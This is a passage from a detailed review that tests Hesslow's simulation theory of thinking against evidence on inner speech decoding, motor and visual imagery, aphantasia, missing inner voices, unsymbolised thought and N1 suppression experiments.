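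The signals for attempted and imagined speech are so similar that a program trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. Programs also trained on inner speech decoded imagined sentences in real time for three participants, with error rates between 14% and 33% for a 50-word vocabulary. For two of those participants, who also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rates were between 26% and 54%.

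All of these people imagined words on request. Thinking to oneself might be different, so Kunz and colleagues looked for inner speech that nobody had requested. T12 saw three arrows, remembered them, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, activity in a speech-related part of her motor cortex carried information about all three arrows, as if she were silently repeating "up, right, up". It carried no detectable information about a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words, or about three connected lines she had to draw. The hand movements were much the same, so preparing to move the hand could not explain the difference.

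In another task, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. A program limited to number words, with no information about their usual order, produced numbers that rose over the course of the count. The results were much poorer for free thought. The program found more words when people recalled song lyrics or other verbal material than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish.

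### Why the words stay silent

These recordings bear on how the brain holds back a covert action, a question Hesslow leaves largely open. Kunz and colleagues compared two possibilities. Imagined words might use combinations of neural activity that have no effect on the muscles, or the same combinations as spoken words at a strength too low to cause movement. The high correlations between activity for imagined and spoken words, and the smaller size of the imagined activity, favour the second possibility. However, the motor-intent signal might act as a gate, or the gate might lie in other motor areas further along the path to the muscles.

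Van Caenegem and colleagues describe recordings from primary motor cortex in which imagined and real wrist movements shared some patterns of activity, while other patterns occurred only in imagery or only in execution. The patterns specific to imagery preserved the dynamics of the movement but had no effect on the muscles. This suggests that an imagined wrist movement is more than a weaker version of a real one, though the same may not be true of other movements.

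The speech recordings are also harder to interpret because listening to a word and reading it silently produced patterns similar to those for trying to say it. In T16, the woman who had had a stroke, the program identified 92.1% of the words she heard but only 80.0% of those she tried to say aloud. Hesslow could answer that hearing a word prompts a covert repetition, since perceptions set off responses in his chain. But Kunz and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the activity instead represents a target, such as the sound of a word, which other motor areas use to work out how to move the mouth. In that case, an electrode in motor cortex would be recording something other than a motor command.

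Evidence from brain scans of inner speech is weaker. Cohen and Zhang asked people in a scanner to say syllables such as "ba" in inner speech, either loudly or softly. Inner speech activated the supplementary motor area near where overt speech did, and loud inner speech produced more activity in speech motor areas than soft inner speech. But only eight people supplied usable data, and the analysis behind these results applies only to those eight. The researchers found no significant effects when they used an analysis that could support conclusions about people in general.

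### Does imagining need more than moving?

Most of the criticism concerns Jeannerod's theory of motor imagery, usually called motor simulation theory, which Grush also attacked. After reviewing the evidence, O'Shea and Moran concluded cautiously that imagining and making a movement share brain regions but do not use identical networks. The differences they list run through the whole motor system:

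| Region | Imagining a movement | Making it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area | More activity towards the front | More activity farther back |
| Parietal lobe | More activity towards the back | More activity in the primary sensory area |
| Primary motor cortex | Weak, and not found consistently | Active |
| Cerebellum | More activity towards the back | More activity towards the front |
| Basal ganglia | Front part of the caudate nucleus | Rear part of the putamen |

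Imagining a movement also tends to activate parts of the prefrontal cortex more strongly than performing it does. O'Shea and Moran suggest that people need these areas to keep the imagined action in mind and to stop themselves from moving, but they stress that researchers don't understand the mental processes behind imagery well enough to say what each region does.

These differences count against the claim that imagery is the same process as movement without the final stage. They are less damaging to Hesslow's theory, in which an action can stop at any level of the frontal hierarchy. If so, someone who imagines a movement without specifying every muscle should show relatively more activity in the higher, forward areas, and people do. The theory offers less explanation for the shifts within the parietal lobe and the cerebellum.

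The psychologist Scott Glover and his colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. In their motor-cognitive model, imagined and real actions share early planning but then rely on different processes. A real movement uses fast sensorimotor circuits with feedback from the body, whereas an imagined one depends on executive functions, the general abilities used to hold information in mind and control attention. Van Caenegem and colleagues describe two tests of this. Doing mental arithmetic made people take longer to imagine a movement but not to make it. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain area involved in executive control, also slowed imagery without impairing real movement.

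This is hard to explain if imagery and movement use the same machinery, because disturbing that machinery should affect both. A defender of the simulation hypothesis could reply that the two tasks differ in the source of their sensations. Somebody who reaches for a cup feels the arm move, but somebody who imagines reaching has to generate that feeling. Generating it could be what slows imagery, and the covert action itself might be no harder to prepare than an overt one. The duration of imagery alone doesn't show which part of it has slowed down.

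Van Caenegem and colleagues tested the model on a much larger scale by combining 697 papers on brain activity: 134 on motor imagery, 71 on real movement and 492 on working memory. Their method represents each reported peak of activity as a small blurred ball in a standard brain, then finds where balls from different experiments cluster more than expected by chance. The working memory network included 60% of the motor imagery network, but the movement network included only 28% of it.

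The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the working-memory network was almost two and a half times as large as the movement network and so had more chance to overlap with the imagery network. Even if the movement network had lain entirely inside the imagery network, it would have covered only about 69% of the imagery network. When the researchers matched the networks for size, the overlaps became 36% and 32%, so most of the imagery network fell outside each of the others.

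The finding also fits both theories, because it identifies shared brain regions without establishing what they do. For Hesslow, keeping something in mind for a few seconds is a sustained covert action, so he should expect motor imagery and working memory to overlap. For Glover, the overlap shows that imagery depends on general cognitive resources. But the finding makes it implausible that imagery is *merely* movement without muscles, since the scans would then show much more overlap between imagery and movement.

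### Imagining effects instead of commands

Bach and colleagues raise the most serious objection to the simulation hypothesis, because they dispute the direction in which imagery works. They start from the fact that people know almost nothing about how they move. Someone who snaps their fingers usually can't say which muscles are involved or even what makes the sound. William James wrote that "we are only conversant with the outward results of our volition". James and others held that people control their bodies by thinking of the result they want, such as the sound of the snap, and that learned associations then activate the movement that usually causes it.

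If people act this way, planning an ordinary action involves something like imagery, and imagining an action is the same planning, prevented from causing movement. The review *Imagining the way forward* gives the example of picking up a cup, in which a person first imagines holding the cup and that image then activates a basic motor plan. In Hesslow's chain, the prepared action (r1) leads to the expected perception (s2), whereas Bach and colleagues start with an image of s2, which tends to activate r1. The motor activity that scanners and electrodes detect could then result from the imagery without helping to produce it.

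Several of their examples are hard to explain if imagery always begins with a motor command. People who hold a pendulum and imagine it swinging make it swing with tiny hand movements, although they are not imagining their hand and often don't notice these movements. In keyhole surgery, a surgeon moves the hand up to make the instrument go down, and imagining the instrument's motion is enough to prepare the opposite hand motion. People also tend to imagine a movement without the errors they would make in reality, which suggests that their images come from knowledge of how the action should look and feel.

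Bach and colleagues reinterpret the timing evidence in a similar way. Real movements obey Fitts' law, which says that they take longer when the target is farther away or smaller:

movement time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

Here a and b are constants for the person and the task, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds the same time, b. Imagined movements follow the same law. Jeannerod's supporters took this as a sign that imagery uses the motor system, where they thought the law arose. But everyone has seen and felt thousands of movements that follow the law, and may have learned it from them. To rule this out, an experiment would need a constraint that comes from the body and that participants have never perceived. Bach and colleagues knew of no convincing demonstration of this kind.

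They also cite a study by Raffin and colleagues of amputees who still felt their missing limb. The participants either tried to move the phantom limb or only imagined moving it. Trying to move it activated the primary motor and sensory areas more strongly, while imagining the movement produced more activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. There were corresponding differences when they moved or imagined moving their intact limb. This is consistent with the recordings from T17, in which attempted and imagined movements also produced different brain activity even though the body did nothing. The study doesn't by itself show that imagery involves no motor activity, since an area can be less active in one task than in another and still contribute to both.

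One of Bach and colleagues' arguments doesn't apply to Hesslow's theory. They object that standard accounts don't explain where the commands for an imagined action come from, and ask why someone who already knows what to imagine would first need to find the right command. In Hesslow's chain, the preceding perception prompts the next command, so the thinker doesn't have to know in advance what will appear. Unplanned trains of thought are harder for Bach and colleagues to explain, because their account needs something to select each new effect.

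Bach and colleagues' position is also closer to Hesslow's than the title of their article suggests. They accept that the associations work in both directions, so that an activated movement can call up further effects that the person did not set out to imagine. They regard this as an optional second route, useful for details such as exact timing, whereas Hesslow makes it the main one. O'Shea and Bek (2024), in *The complex interplay between perception, cognition, and action*, agree that effects are essential to planning and imagining actions but dispute that motor imagery is non-motoric. They question whether the brain separates effects from motor processes at all. Their objection is serious because Bach and colleagues themselves report that many groups of neurons respond both to an action and to its perceived results, so activity in these neurons doesn't show whether they represent the action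 or its results.

The order of events is a better test. Cohen and Zhang cite recordings in which the speech motor area became active before the auditory cortex during inner speech, as Hesslow's chain requires. Proponents of an effect-based account can still place the imagined sound at an earlier stage of planning, outside the auditory cortex, but they would then need to specify where it occurs.

### Activity that accompanies thought and activity that thought requires

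Recordings can show that motor areas are active while people think, and the best ones can show what people are thinking about. But they can't show that people need this activity to think, just as Jacobson's electrodes couldn't show that people need their tongues to count silently. To test whether the activity is necessary, researchers have to disrupt it and see how thinking changes.

The disturbances tried so far give only partial answers. According to O'Shea and Moran, interfering with the lower parietal lobe, by injury or by magnetic stimulation, can impair both real and imagined movement, which suggests that the two share something essential. But Bach and colleagues would also expect to find knowledge of an action's effects in the parietal lobe, so the result does not show that a motor command is the essential part. Stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex slows only imagined movement,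 but that area helps control much besides movement.

In one experiment with T12, Kunz and colleagues had her remember sequences of arrows either by silently repeating the directions or by picturing the arrows while suppressing inner words. The speech-related part of her motor cortex carried significantly more information about the sequence when she used words. She then drew the arrows, and made no mistakes with either method. The extra speech activity therefore depended on how she remembered the sequence, and she could do the task without it.

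This is compatible with the simulation hypothesis, because picturing the arrows might involve covert movements of the eyes or hand instead of covert speech. But it means that no single motor area is likely to be necessary for thought in general. A more feasible test would be to disrupt the speech-related area while a person keeps a sequence in mind. If recall failed when the person used words but succeeded when they used pictures, the covert speech would be part of the verbal thinking. If recall succeeded in both cases, activity in that area would be unnecessary for inner words, as was the twitching Jacobson recorded in his subjects' tongues and lips.

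## Experiments on simulated perception and on people without imagery

T12, the woman who silently repeated "up, right, up", could also remember the arrows by picturing them. According to Hesslow's second assumption, picturing something activates sensory areas much as seeing it does. His evidence came from reaction times, brain scans and patients with brain damage, and he found the scans the most convincing.

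### Rotated blocks and a remembered square

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people drawings of two objects built from cubes and asked whether they were the same object or mirror images. The larger the angle between the objects, the longer people took, and the increase was steady:

time in seconds ≈ 1 + angle in degrees ÷ 60

People took about one second to compare two objects at the same angle and about three seconds to compare two objects 120° apart. They seemed to turn one object in their minds until it lined up with the other.

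In 2012 Hesslow called such experiments hard to evaluate because the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had proposed another explanation, that people who imagine an event reproduce what they know about it. Someone who imagines a yellow filter sliding over a blue disc will "see" whatever colour they believe the two would make together, because no laws of optics act on the image to correct that belief. Similarly, people know that a real object turns through all the angles in between, so they may take longer to imagine larger turns even if nothing in their heads rotates. Bach and colleagues later made a similar point about imagined movements and Fitts' law.

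In the imagery debate, Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are picture-like and laid out in space, while Pylyshyn thought they were closer to descriptions. Hesslow sees no need to take sides, because his hypothesis requires only that activity from within the brain can activate sensory areas. A simulated doorway has to prompt the next step whether or not it resembles a picture. He is right that the format doesn't matter to his hypothesis, but Pylyshyn's explanation of the timing is still a problem. If people can produce the timing results from knowledge alone, those results are not evidence that sensory areas took part.

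Knowledge is a less plausible explanation for what Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti observed in Milan in 1978. They asked two patients with neglect, who failed to notice things on their left after damage to the right side of the brain, to describe the cathedral square from memory. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral, they mostly left out the buildings on the left. When they imagined standing at the cathedral and looking back, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had named before. The patients evidently knew about both sides of the square, but what they could report depended on where they imagined standing.

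Neglect is mainly a disorder of attention, however. The patients could have lost the ability to direct attention to the left, in both real and imagined scenes, while their visual areas worked normally. In 1993 Cecilia Guariglia and colleagues described a man who neglected the left side only in imagination, so neglect of imagined scenes can occur without neglect of real ones. Under Hesslow's theory, the Milan result may be better evidence of a missing covert action, a turn to the left, than of a missing simulated perception.

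### Which visual areas imagery needs

Brain measurements address the second assumption more directly. In 1977 Davidson and Schwartz found that imagining flashes of light increased electrical activity in the visual cortex, while imagining a touch on the arm increased it in the area that receives signals from the arm. Later scans showed activity in the primary visual cortex when people imagined or remembered something visual. Looking at faces, houses and chairs produces slightly different patterns of activity, and these differences also appear when people imagine those objects.

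Hesslow's theory also requires simulated perceptions to have effects, since each one has to prompt the next response. When people imagined exercising their legs, their breathing and heart rates rose in proportion to the imagined effort, but the covert action could have caused this rather than any simulated feeling. An experiment by Ronald Finke is better evidence. People who look through prisms that shift the scene sideways point to the wrong place at first and then adapt. Finke found that people adapted in the same way when they only imagined making the errors.

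Hesslow (2012) wrote that imagery strongly activates the primary visual cortex. *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus* (Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues, 2021) pooled 27 experiments with 380 participants, and its results cast doubt on this. Visual imagery consistently activated frontal and parietal areas and one region of the left fusiform gyrus. This region is on the underside of the temporal lobe, where the brain processes whole objects rather than edges and spots. Imagery did not consistently activate the early visual areas, the first parts of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

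Spagna and colleagues' method could easily have missed a weak signal. It used only peaks of activity from whole-brain analyses, so they excluded most studies that examined a chosen region or decoded patterns of activity. They also analyzed ten experiments that compared imagery with rest. The early visual areas again did not appear, but neither did the left fusiform gyrus, so an area's absence from that analysis means little. An earlier meta-analysis, *The neural correlates of visual imagery*, had found that imagery typically activates the primary visual cortex even when people's eyes are closed.

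Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, suggests why the findings conflict. Early visual areas respond to fine details, such as where an edge lies, so their activity should change with every detail of an image. If people imagine an apple slightly differently each time, an average over many attempts could show nothing. She thinks researchers should ask how the activity relates to the details of the image instead of whether the area is active. *Visual imagery of familiar people and places in category selective cortex* reports a possible example. The researchers could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which place somebody was imagining, but not which person, perhaps because the places differed more in visual detail.

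Brain damage can show whether an area is necessary for imagery. Hesslow pointed out in 2002 that many patients with damage to the visual cortex lose the ability to form images. But Spagna and colleagues cite patients whose imagery was intact despite damage confined to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, including some who were blind because both sides were damaged. Imagery more often suffers when the damage extends further forward, especially into the left temporal lobe. *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* compared an architect who had lost his imagery after a stroke with four other stroke patients. His scores on tests of perception and thinking were similar to theirs, but only he reported severe problems with imagery, and only he had damage in two particular places, one of them in the left fusiform gyrus.

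So people can probably form images without early visual areas. This contradicts Hesslow's statement that imagining is essentially the same process as seeing, but is compatible with a weaker version of his second assumption. Someone could simulate the sight of a doorway without simulating each of its edges, just as someone can prepare "going to Paris" without choosing which muscles to use.

For *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks* (2026), Anderson, Salvo and colleagues scanned people as they imagined various scenes and conversations, and as they looked at scenes and listened to speech. Imagining and perceiving activated some of the same areas, but mostly in networks that serve several senses rather than in the neighbouring areas that serve only one. This is harder to reconcile with the simulation theory. If it is true of thinking in general, "simulated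 perception" may be too sensory a name, and the theory moves closer to the amodal theories it competes with. The participants imagined whole situations, though, and someone who imagines a single object may rely more on visual areas.

### The same neurons for seeing and imagining

As with inner speech, brain scans cannot show whether seeing and imagining use the same neurons, but recordings of single neurons could. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, describe an experiment that used such recordings, published by Varun Wadia and colleagues as *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (*Science*, April 2026). Wadia's team recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, the area for recognising objects that includes much of the fusiform gyrus. The participants were 16 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate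 the source of their seizures.

The researchers first worked out how these neurons respond to things people see. They used an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects to describe each picture by 50 numbers, which together place the picture at a point in a space of visual features. About 80% of the visually responsive neurons each had a preferred direction, or axis, in this space. Such a neuron's response depends on how far the picture lies along its axis. With only two features, the calculation is

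score = (feature 1 × axis 1) + (feature 2 × axis 2)

Suppose a neuron's axis is (0.8, 0.6). A picture of a saxophone with the features (3, 1) scores 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, and a picture of a bird with the features (−1, 2) scores −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, so the neuron responds much more to the saxophone. If imagining uses the same code, the neuron should also respond more when the person closes their eyes and thinks of the saxophone than when they think of the bird.

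Six of the patients later imagined objects they had seen. Of 107 neurons with a preferred axis, 43 (about 40%) became active again, and their responses followed the same axes as before. The researchers could use this activity to reconstruct what the patients were imagining. According to Fleming and Dijkstra, a visual code also explained the activity better than a code based on meaning, which is evidence against the idea that visual areas only reflect an amodal concept. They think 40% is probably a lower bound, partly because the recordings are noisy.

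This is the best evidence so far for simulated perception, though it comes from six patients who imagined things on request shortly after seeing them. It also complicates Hume's idea that thoughts are faint copies of impressions. Wadia told Michigan Public, in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), that the neurons reactivated "with roughly equal strength". But in T12's motor cortex, the patterns were weaker for imagined words than for attempted ones. An image might therefore be faint because fewer neurons take part, rather than because each responds less.

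The recordings do not show what made the neurons fire. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports that the team plans to look for the source of this signal. Hesslow would expect the source to be in the frontal lobes, where the brain prepares actions.

### How the brain tells imagination from reality

If imagining a saxophone reactivates the neurons that respond to a real one, it is not obvious why people don't believe they are seeing a saxophone. People do sometimes confuse imagining with seeing. In 1910 Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects while she secretly projected very dim pictures of them. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts that her subjects mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Some later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, partly because people went through many trials and could guess the purpose, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?*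 (2023).

Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming avoided this problem by testing each person only once. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, they proposed that the brain mixes signals from the eyes with signals from imagination and treats the result as real if it is strong enough:

judged real if: signal from the eyes + signal from imagination > threshold

On this account, a vivid image can push a faint or absent pattern over the threshold, so people report seeing something they only imagined. Perky's subjects instead thought they were imagining pictures they were actually seeing, because the light from the pictures was too weak to reach the threshold.

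In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues looked for this signal with a brain scanner. People imagined a pattern while watching a noisy screen on which a faint pattern sometimes appeared, then said whether a real one had appeared. Trial-to-trial changes in fusiform gyrus activity predicted when people would mistake imagination for reality. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe this activity as a signal that higher brain regions monitor.

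Hesslow's chain contains no mechanism for telling simulated perception from real perception, but it seems to need one. A simulated open doorway must be able to prompt the next covert action, yet someone who mistook it for a real one would walk into a closed door. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue more generally that the way imagination guides behaviour limits how a brain can distinguish imagination from reality. A group of neurons that fires only above a certain level of input would do this monitoring mechanically, much like Cotterill's thresholds for movement, so it wouldn't require the inner observer that Hesslow rejects.

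### People who see nothing in their mind's eye

In 2010 Adam Zeman and colleagues described a retired surveyor who could no longer form mental images after a heart procedure but still did well on standard tests of imagery. Many people then wrote to say they had never had such images. Zeman and colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015, and *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* puts its prevalence at about 2% to 5%.

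Suppose someone with aphantasia correctly says how many windows their childhood home had, but reports no image of the house. They may have answered without simulating anything, which would count against Hesslow's claim about thinking. They may instead have simulated looking at the house without experiencing an image. Or they may have had an image but failed to report it because they took "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech.

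Differences in pupil response, perception and memory make it unlikely that most people with aphantasia have ordinary images and merely describe them differently. Imagining something bright normally makes the pupils contract, and imagining a pattern can influence what a person sees soon afterwards. *Missing images*, a review of memory in aphantasia and blindness, reports that both effects are weaker in people with aphantasia. They also remember fewer details of their own lives.

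The hypothesis does not require simulated perceptions to be visual. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia report weaker imagery in other senses too, though not all of them lack it completely. Their spatial abilities seemed unaffected. Someone with aphantasia could count the windows of a house by simulating a walk around it and feeling where each window is. This is a reasonable defence for one task, but if Hesslow's supporters can always suggest another sense, reports of aphantasia will never count against the hypothesis. They need to specify which sense a person uses and then find activity in the corresponding brain area.

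*Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the possibility of simulation without experience. The researchers scanned people with and without aphantasia while they tried to imagine patterns. A computer program could identify the patterns from activity in the primary visual cortex equally well for both groups. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, told Medianet (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious.

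But the activity differed between the groups in two ways. Each side of the brain normally handles the opposite side of the visual field, but in people with aphantasia, the informative activity was instead on the same side as the thing they were trying to imagine. Researchers also used cross-decoding, which means training a program on brain activity from when people see things and then applying it to activity from when they imagine them. This worked for people with imagery but not for people with aphantasia.

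Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, therefore object to calling this activity unconscious imagery, because the activity lacks the perception-like pattern associated with imagery. Their objection applies directly to Hesslow's second assumption, that simulated perception resembles ordinary perception. If a program can tell two attempts to imagine something apart, this shows only that the activity differs consistently between them. The difference could come from where people direct their attention, for example, rather than from anything like a simulated sight.

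If the test is instead whether the activity has the effects of a real perception, the evidence is mixed. The weaker pupil response suggests that something is missing. But *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports that researchers could reconstruct remembered pictures equally well from activity in the early visual cortex of people with strong and weak imagery. In both groups, the information in the signal also closely matched how precisely people remembered. The activity may therefore help people with aphantasia remember what they saw, even if it doesn't resemble seeing.

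Chang and colleagues found that people with aphantasia also had a weaker response in the primary visual cortex when they looked at something real. This fits Hesslow's view well, because if seeing and imagining share mechanisms, a difference in one should often come with a difference in the other. Fleming and Dijkstra leave open whether the lack of conscious imagery comes from the form of the visual activity or from a failure of other regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, to access it.

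### People without an inner voice

In Hesslow's example of a silent conversation, the thinker must "hear" each prepared word. Some people say they hear no such voice. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed calling this "anendophasia" in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024). They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot.

People with little inner speech did worse than others at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, and at memorising words, some of which sounded alike. They did about as well as others at switching between simple tasks, which psychologists had thought people manage by silently reminding themselves what to do. The two groups also showed no difference in how categories affected their judgments of pictures.

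The poorer scores suggest that the reports describe a real difference in how people think, as the pupil measurements do for aphantasia. The equal scores show that some tasks need less inner speech than psychologists had assumed, but not that anybody thought without simulation. Nedergaard said that some participants told the tasks apart by tapping a different finger for each, so they used a movement where others might use a word. Most people in the group also reported *little* inner speech rather than none.

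Even among people who have an inner voice, the evidence for simulated hearing is inconsistent. *Neural tracking of speech mental imagery during rhythmic inner counting* reports no involvement of the auditory cortex when people counted silently, but it mentions an earlier experiment in which imagining speech changed how loud the next real sound seemed. Asking people to imagine speech may partly explain the inconsistency. In 2016, Russell Hurlburt and colleagues scanned five people and found that activity in the main hearing area fell when they produced inner speech on request and rose when it occurred spontaneously.

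Hesslow would expect that rise. But spontaneous inner speech had no significant effect on the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, where silent conversation begins in his account. With only five people, the scans could easily have missed an effect. Even so, experiments in which people imagine words on request, including most of those with T12, may be weaker evidence about ordinary thinking than they seem.

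### Thoughts without words or images

Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades collecting samples of ordinary experience. His participants carry a device that beeps at random times. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with them. In one case, a woman was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure about what she was wondering, but reported no words, no picture of either vehicle and no other symbol. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. In a 2008 study of 30 students that he ran with Christopher Heavey, it occurred in about a fifth of the samples.

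If these reports are accurate, unsymbolised thinking is a more serious challenge to Hesslow than aphantasia or anendophasia. A person who lacks one kind of imagery might use another, but these participants report a specific conscious thought with no sensory content. Such thinking would also contradict Carruthers's view that all conscious thought is sensory. He has suggested that people in such cases quickly interpret their own behaviour and situation, and mistake the interpretation for a thought they experienced.

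Hurlburt's own work gives some reason for caution about such reports, because he found that people are often wrong about what their inner lives are generally like. Some who say they constantly talk to themselves discover from the beeper samples that they hardly ever do. He concludes that people need training and careful questioning, and that brief reports about a single moment are more reliable than general claims. This makes the samples more credible than questionnaires, but an interviewer who expects unsymbolised thoughts may help to produce them.

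Hesslow could accept the reports and say that the simulation happened without being felt. He allows covert actions as abstract as "going to Paris", so the woman could have been preparing to meet a car and then a truck, with too little sensory activity for her to notice. Researchers could test this by combining the beeper with recordings from inside the brain. If they could decode the car and the truck from her visual or motor areas just before the beep, in patterns like those for seeing a vehicle or getting into one, she would have been simulating without knowing it. If they could decode the two only from areas that respond to meaning, this would be a clear case of thought without simulation.

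Such a case would not refute his weaker 2012 claim, which is about "at least some very important kinds of thinking". But if a fifth of ordinary moments contain unsymbolised thoughts, the exception would be large.

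## Evidence that covert actions call up perceptions

Visual neurons fired when patients imagined a saxophone, but either a covert action or a memory of the picture could have caused this. Hesslow's third assumption, anticipation, requires that covert actions can cause such firing. In 2012, Hesslow thought there was little direct evidence that they can, but plenty of indirect evidence.

The brain has connections that could let covert actions call up perceptions. Nerve fibres run from the frontal lobe to all parts of the sensory cortex, and a monkey's own movements change how neurons respond in an area that combines several senses. These findings don't show that people use such connections to think.

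### Turning, tilting and looking

If a covert hand movement turns an imagined object, a real hand movement should interfere with mental rotation. In 1998 Mark Wexler, Stephen Kosslyn and Alain Berthoz had people turn a joystick they couldn't see while they mentally rotated a picture. People were faster and made fewer errors when the hand and the image turned in the same direction. Changing the speed of the hand also changed the speed of the mental rotation, which is hard to explain by distraction alone.

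Hesslow concludes that a simulated movement controls the image. But the hand was really moving, so the feeling of it turning could have influenced the image without any covert action. In 2001 Kosslyn and colleagues also found that people used different brain mechanisms to imagine turning an object themselves than to imagine an outside force turning it. Hesslow can accept this, since he allows one perception to call up another. But covert action explains less of our thinking if this happens often.

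In 1999 Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people how far a glass of water could tilt before it spilled. For a straight-sided glass that is at least half full, the answer is

tan(spilling angle) = 2 × distance from water to rim ÷ width of glass

When the water is 3 cm below the rim, a glass 6 cm wide spills at a tilt of 45° and a glass 9 cm wide at about 34°. People predicted the angle better when they imagined moving the glass. Imagining the action seems to have let them use knowledge of its result that they could not use otherwise. But someone who has emptied many glasses may know how far the hand turns before the water comes out, without having to simulate the sight of water reaching the rim.

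When people recall a scene while looking at a blank screen, their eyes tend to move as if they were scanning the scene. Roger Johansson and colleagues found in 2006 that this also happens with scenes people know only from a spoken description, even in complete darkness, so the eyes can't just be repeating movements from when the person first saw the scene. Hesslow holds that looking left calls up an image of whatever was on the left, but the image could equally come first and cause the eye movement.

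Bruno Laeng and Dinu-Stefan Teodorescu came closer to testing whether the eye movements or the mental image comes first. In 2002 they found that people remembered a picture more accurately when their eyes followed a similar path during viewing and recall. People who had to keep their eyes still during recall did worse. This suggests that the movements help, but keeping the eyes still takes effort, which could disturb memory. Keeping them still also doesn't stop a person from *preparing* to move them.

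Finke's experiment with prisms is better evidence for the effects of simulated perceptions than for their source. Suppose prisms shift the scene 10 cm to the right, so that a person points 10 cm too far right, and each attempt corrects a fifth of the remaining error:

10 → 8 → 6.4 → 5.1 → 4.1 cm

If the prisms came off at this point, the person would point about 6 cm too far left. This after-effect shows that the brain has adjusted its commands. Finke's participants adapted after only imagining the errors, but he had asked them to imagine missing. Without this instruction, preparing to point at a target should call up the sight of a finger *on* the target, so anticipation is unlikely to have supplied the imagined errors.

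Hesslow also cites patients who are paralysed on one side of the body but unaware of it. Some apparently feel the paralysed arm move when they try to move it, whereas people with a frozen phantom limb feel no movement when they try. The patients' experience fits well with the idea that a command to move calls up the anticipated feeling of movement. But brain damage may also have kept them from noticing that the arm stayed still, in which case they may have believed that it moved without feeling any movement.

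### Matching an imagined syllable with a real one

Inner speech allows a better-controlled test, because researchers can play a real sound just when the imagined one should occur. Electrodes on the scalp record a wave called the N1 about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. Louder sounds produce a larger N1, and people's own speech usually produces a smaller one than the same sounds played back to them. The standard explanation is that the brain predicts the sound from a copy of the speech command. If covert speech leads to the same prediction, it should reduce the N1 to a real sound, but only when that sound matches the imagined one.

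Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, tested this with 42 people. On a visual cue, participants imagined saying "ba" or "bi" just as a man's voice in their headphones said one of the two. In other blocks, they only listened. The N1, an early brain response to sound, was smaller when the syllables matched than when they differed (p = 0.015) or when participants only listened (p = 0.008). Imagining the wrong syllable made no detectable difference compared with listening. Participants couldn't know which syllable they would hear, so differences in attention beforehand can't explain why matching mattered.

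In *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, the same research group replicated the result in 129 new participants (Whitford, Spencer and colleagues, 2025; p = 0.002 for matching versus different syllables). The average difference was about 0.4 microvolts, compared with about 0.9 in 2017, though the experiments used different reference electrodes. The effect also depends on timing. *Inner speech is accompanied by a temporally-precise and content-specific corollary discharge* reports no reduction when the real syllable came before or after the imagined one.

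Patel proposed a simpler explanation, that preparing to imagine "ba" makes people expect to hear "ba". Whitford, Godwin and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* (2026). They asked 70 people to remember a syllable shown on the screen but did not tell them to say it inwardly. The participants' N1 was no smaller when they heard that syllable. The researchers estimated a 3% probability that the effect of matching versus different syllables was even half as large as the one from 2025.

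The reduction did not occur without the covert action. However, the researchers compared different people in separate experiments, and participants who did not use inner speech also had nothing to do at a precise moment. A better comparison would have people imagine *hearing* the syllable at that moment, since an imagined sound might reduce the N1 without any covert action.

Xing Tian and David Poeppel compared imagined speaking with imagined hearing by recording the brain's magnetic fields. According to *Mental imagery of speech*, imagined speaking produced activity over the parietal lobe, followed about 150 to 170 milliseconds later by activity over the temporal lobes that resembled the response to a real sound. When people imagined hearing, the temporal activity appeared without this delay. The order supports a separate route from action to sound, although the earlier activity was parietal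 and Hesslow's chain starts in the frontal lobes.

In this experiment, Tian and Poeppel asked people to imagine moving their mouths without imagining the sound, but *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* points out that it is extremely hard to imagine saying "ba" without hearing it. Hesslow would expect this, because preparing the syllable should call up its sound. However, participants could also have imagined the sound separately, and the recordings would look much the same.

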